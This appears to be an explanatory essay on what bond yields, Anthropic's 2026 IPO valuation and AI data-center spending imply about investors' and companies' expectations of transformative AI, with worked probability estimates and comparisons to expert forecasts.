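Too many things affect the level of interest rates to isolate the effect of AI, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond yields changed around the release of new models. The latest version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It tracks yields for up to 30 trading days before and after each release, and uses a regression to separate the effects of releases that came close together.

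Yields fell, in some cases by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this was chance, the calculation was repeated 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. Over a window of 15 trading days before and after each release, the estimated probability of so large a movement by chance was about 4 percent, after correcting for testing many kinds of bond. Over the full 30-day window, it was 13 percent. A different test, which doesn't assume that companies release models at random times, gave 8 and 15 percent for the two windows.

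They also divided the releases by how the median Metaculus forecast for AGI changed afterwards. It moved closer after 17 releases and further away after 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17. A fall at least that large would occur by chance 0.7 percent of the time in the shorter window and 4 percent of the time in the longer one.

This is fairly good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI progress, but yields fell, whereas the interest-rate argument predicts that they should rise if good news about AI makes people expect explosive growth or extinction. In a simple version of the theory, the average release would have lowered investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points. It could also have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 percentage points. Neither is an obvious reaction to a better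 AI model.

Other explanations don't require investors to be pessimistic about AI:

- **Government debt becomes safer.** *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a blog post written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, notes that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending. An extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would add about $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. If investors fully allowed for that, yields would fall by about 0.7 points.
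- **The gains go to a minority.** Caleb Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for different kinds of households. The safe interest rate in it falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year.
- **Growth brings new things to buy.** An earlier post, *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI leads to treatments that slow aging, for example, people may save more in order to afford them.

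Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of insurance against a US government default, which is some evidence against the debt explanation. Chow and colleagues had anticipated the point about inequality, arguing that rich investors have the most influence on bond prices, so rates should still rise if the rich expect to become far richer. The type of model may matter too. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

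Uncertainty can also hold rates down, because cautious people save more when they cannot tell what the future will bring. Wachter and Wachter calculated safe rates for an economy with a 4 percent chance each year of another jump in AI productivity. The table shows their results for moderately cautious investors, along with the extra return those investors would demand for holding shares:

| Scenario | Safe real rate | Extra return on shares |
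|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.63% | 0.39% |
| Moderate | 3.81% | 0.42% |
| Transformative | 4.00% | 0.55% |
| Singularity | 4.18% | 1.00% |
| AI makes up nearly the whole economy | 4.16% | 3.53% |

If investors are very cautious, the safe rate in the last scenario is only 0.08 points higher than without AI. Safer government debt could offset another 0.2 to 0.4 points of any rise.

Low rates are therefore compatible with a moderate chance of a very large payoff. But Wachter and Wachter's 4 percent is far below the roughly 25 percent a year that Amodei's odds imply, so their result doesn't show that rates would stay low if investors agreed with him.

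All of this evidence is about investors, who may know less than the companies do. A company leader who privately expected explosive growth would consider long-term loans at these rates extremely cheap. The hyperscalers sharply increased their borrowing in 2026, but Microsoft and Alphabet still had ample room to borrow more.

### What Anthropic's share price implies

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, November 19, 2026. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put the company's value at $1.3 trillion at that price, while *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026) put it at about $1.75 trillion.

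The difference comes from the number of shares. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) found that 13.1 billion shares would exist after the sale, worth $1.27 trillion at the closing price. Anthropic then enlarged the sale, bringing the value to about $1.3 trillion.

Employees hold options and stock awards that could become another 2.8 billion shares. Counting these shares raises the total to about $1.55 trillion. The $1.75 trillion figure requires about 18 billion shares, so it presumably also includes shares that Anthropic may issue later. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traced the conflicting valuations published before the sale to the same differences in which shares were counted.

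A share price can be turned into a rough probability. Suppose that success means $1 trillion of revenue in 2030, that Anthropic keeps 25 percent of it as profit, and that investors then value the company at 20 times its yearly profit:

1. The profit in 2030 is $250 billion.
2. The company is worth $5 trillion in 2030.
3. At a 15 percent discount rate over four years, that is worth about $2.9 trillion today.
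4. If Anthropic would otherwise be worth nothing, a value of $1.3 trillion implies a chance of success of about 45 percent.

The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Lower value | Implied chance | Higher value | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $500 billion | 91% | $2 trillion | 23% |
| Profit margin | 15% | 76% | 35% | 32% |
| Price as a multiple of profit | 15 | 61% | 30 | 30% |
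| Discount rate | 10% | 38% | 20% | 54% |
| Year of success | 2028 | 34% | 2033 | 69% |

Two other assumptions affect the result as much as those in the table. If Anthropic would still be worth $500 billion today without the $1 trillion of revenue, the implied chance falls to 34 percent. Anyone who buys a share today will also have to split future profits with employees who turn their options into shares. Using the $1.75 trillion valuation to account for this raises the chance to about 61 percent.

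The price limits how distant investors can think the payoff is. At a 15 percent discount rate, even a business guaranteed to be worth $5 trillion would have to reach that value by about 2036 to be worth $1.3 trillion today. At 10 percent, it could take until about 2040. Investors who expect the payoff that late must be nearly certain of it, expect a much larger one, or accept a low return.

But the price can also be explained without $1 trillion of revenue. Before the sale, Euronext published a report that the valuation depended on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028. At a 25 percent margin, that would yield a profit of about $49 billion. The share price would then make sense if investors were willing to pay about 35 times that profit in 2028, a high but not unusual multiple for a company still growing quickly. They would have to expect more growth after 2028, but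 not necessarily AGI.

The implied chance also moves too much to be a careful estimate of Anthropic's prospects. Investors paid $83 a share in the offering, which corresponds to a 39 percent chance. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the shares opened at $111.50, which corresponds to 52 percent. By the close, the implied chance had fallen to about 45 percent. Damodaran had predicted that investors would price AI companies by popular measures such as run rates instead of estimating the value of their future profits. The research firm New Constructs thought Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion.

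### Does the spending run ahead of the science?

In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), the venture capitalist David Cahn argued that only AGI could justify the investments companies were proposing for the next decade. In his view, the chance of AGI implied by data center spending was rising while leading researchers were pushing back their estimates of when it would arrive. He thought Microsoft and Amazon were mostly building for customers who wanted today's AI, and that Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave were betting on AGI.

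Cahn's argument that only AGI could pay for the spending is stronger for proposals than for signed contracts. He mentioned plans for as much as 250 gigawatts of data centers, which would cost about $10 trillion at current prices, while the five hyperscalers' commitments come to $2.8 trillion. His argument is also weaker than it was in 2025, because ordinary revenue has grown much faster than it allowed for. Anthropic's run rate had just passed $5 billion when he wrote, and by the third quarter of 2026 its revenue amounted to $68 billion a year.

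His other claim, that expert forecasts were moving away from AGI, depends on which forecasts one uses. On Metaculus, the median forecast date for AGI moved from about 2060 to about 2028 in the four years to March 2026, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from late 2026 to 2031. The Metaculus question requires a single system to pass a demanding conversation test, show general robotic skills and do well on tests of knowledge, but not to do most jobs.

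In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) a harder question: when will AI outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation? Assuming it happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June. Those dates are about two decades later than Amodei's, although AI could bring in trillions of dollars well before reaching that level.

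Managers who privately agreed with that panel could not justify their current budgets by AGI alone. At a 15 percent discount rate, even a business certain to be worth $10 trillion in 2048 is worth only about $460 billion today, less than the roughly $795 billion the five hyperscalers are spending in 2026. The managers could still justify the budgets if less capable AI brought in enough revenue by the early 2030s. The purchases are strong evidence that companies expect large revenue soon, but they don't show whether the companies expect AGI in 2028 or 2048.
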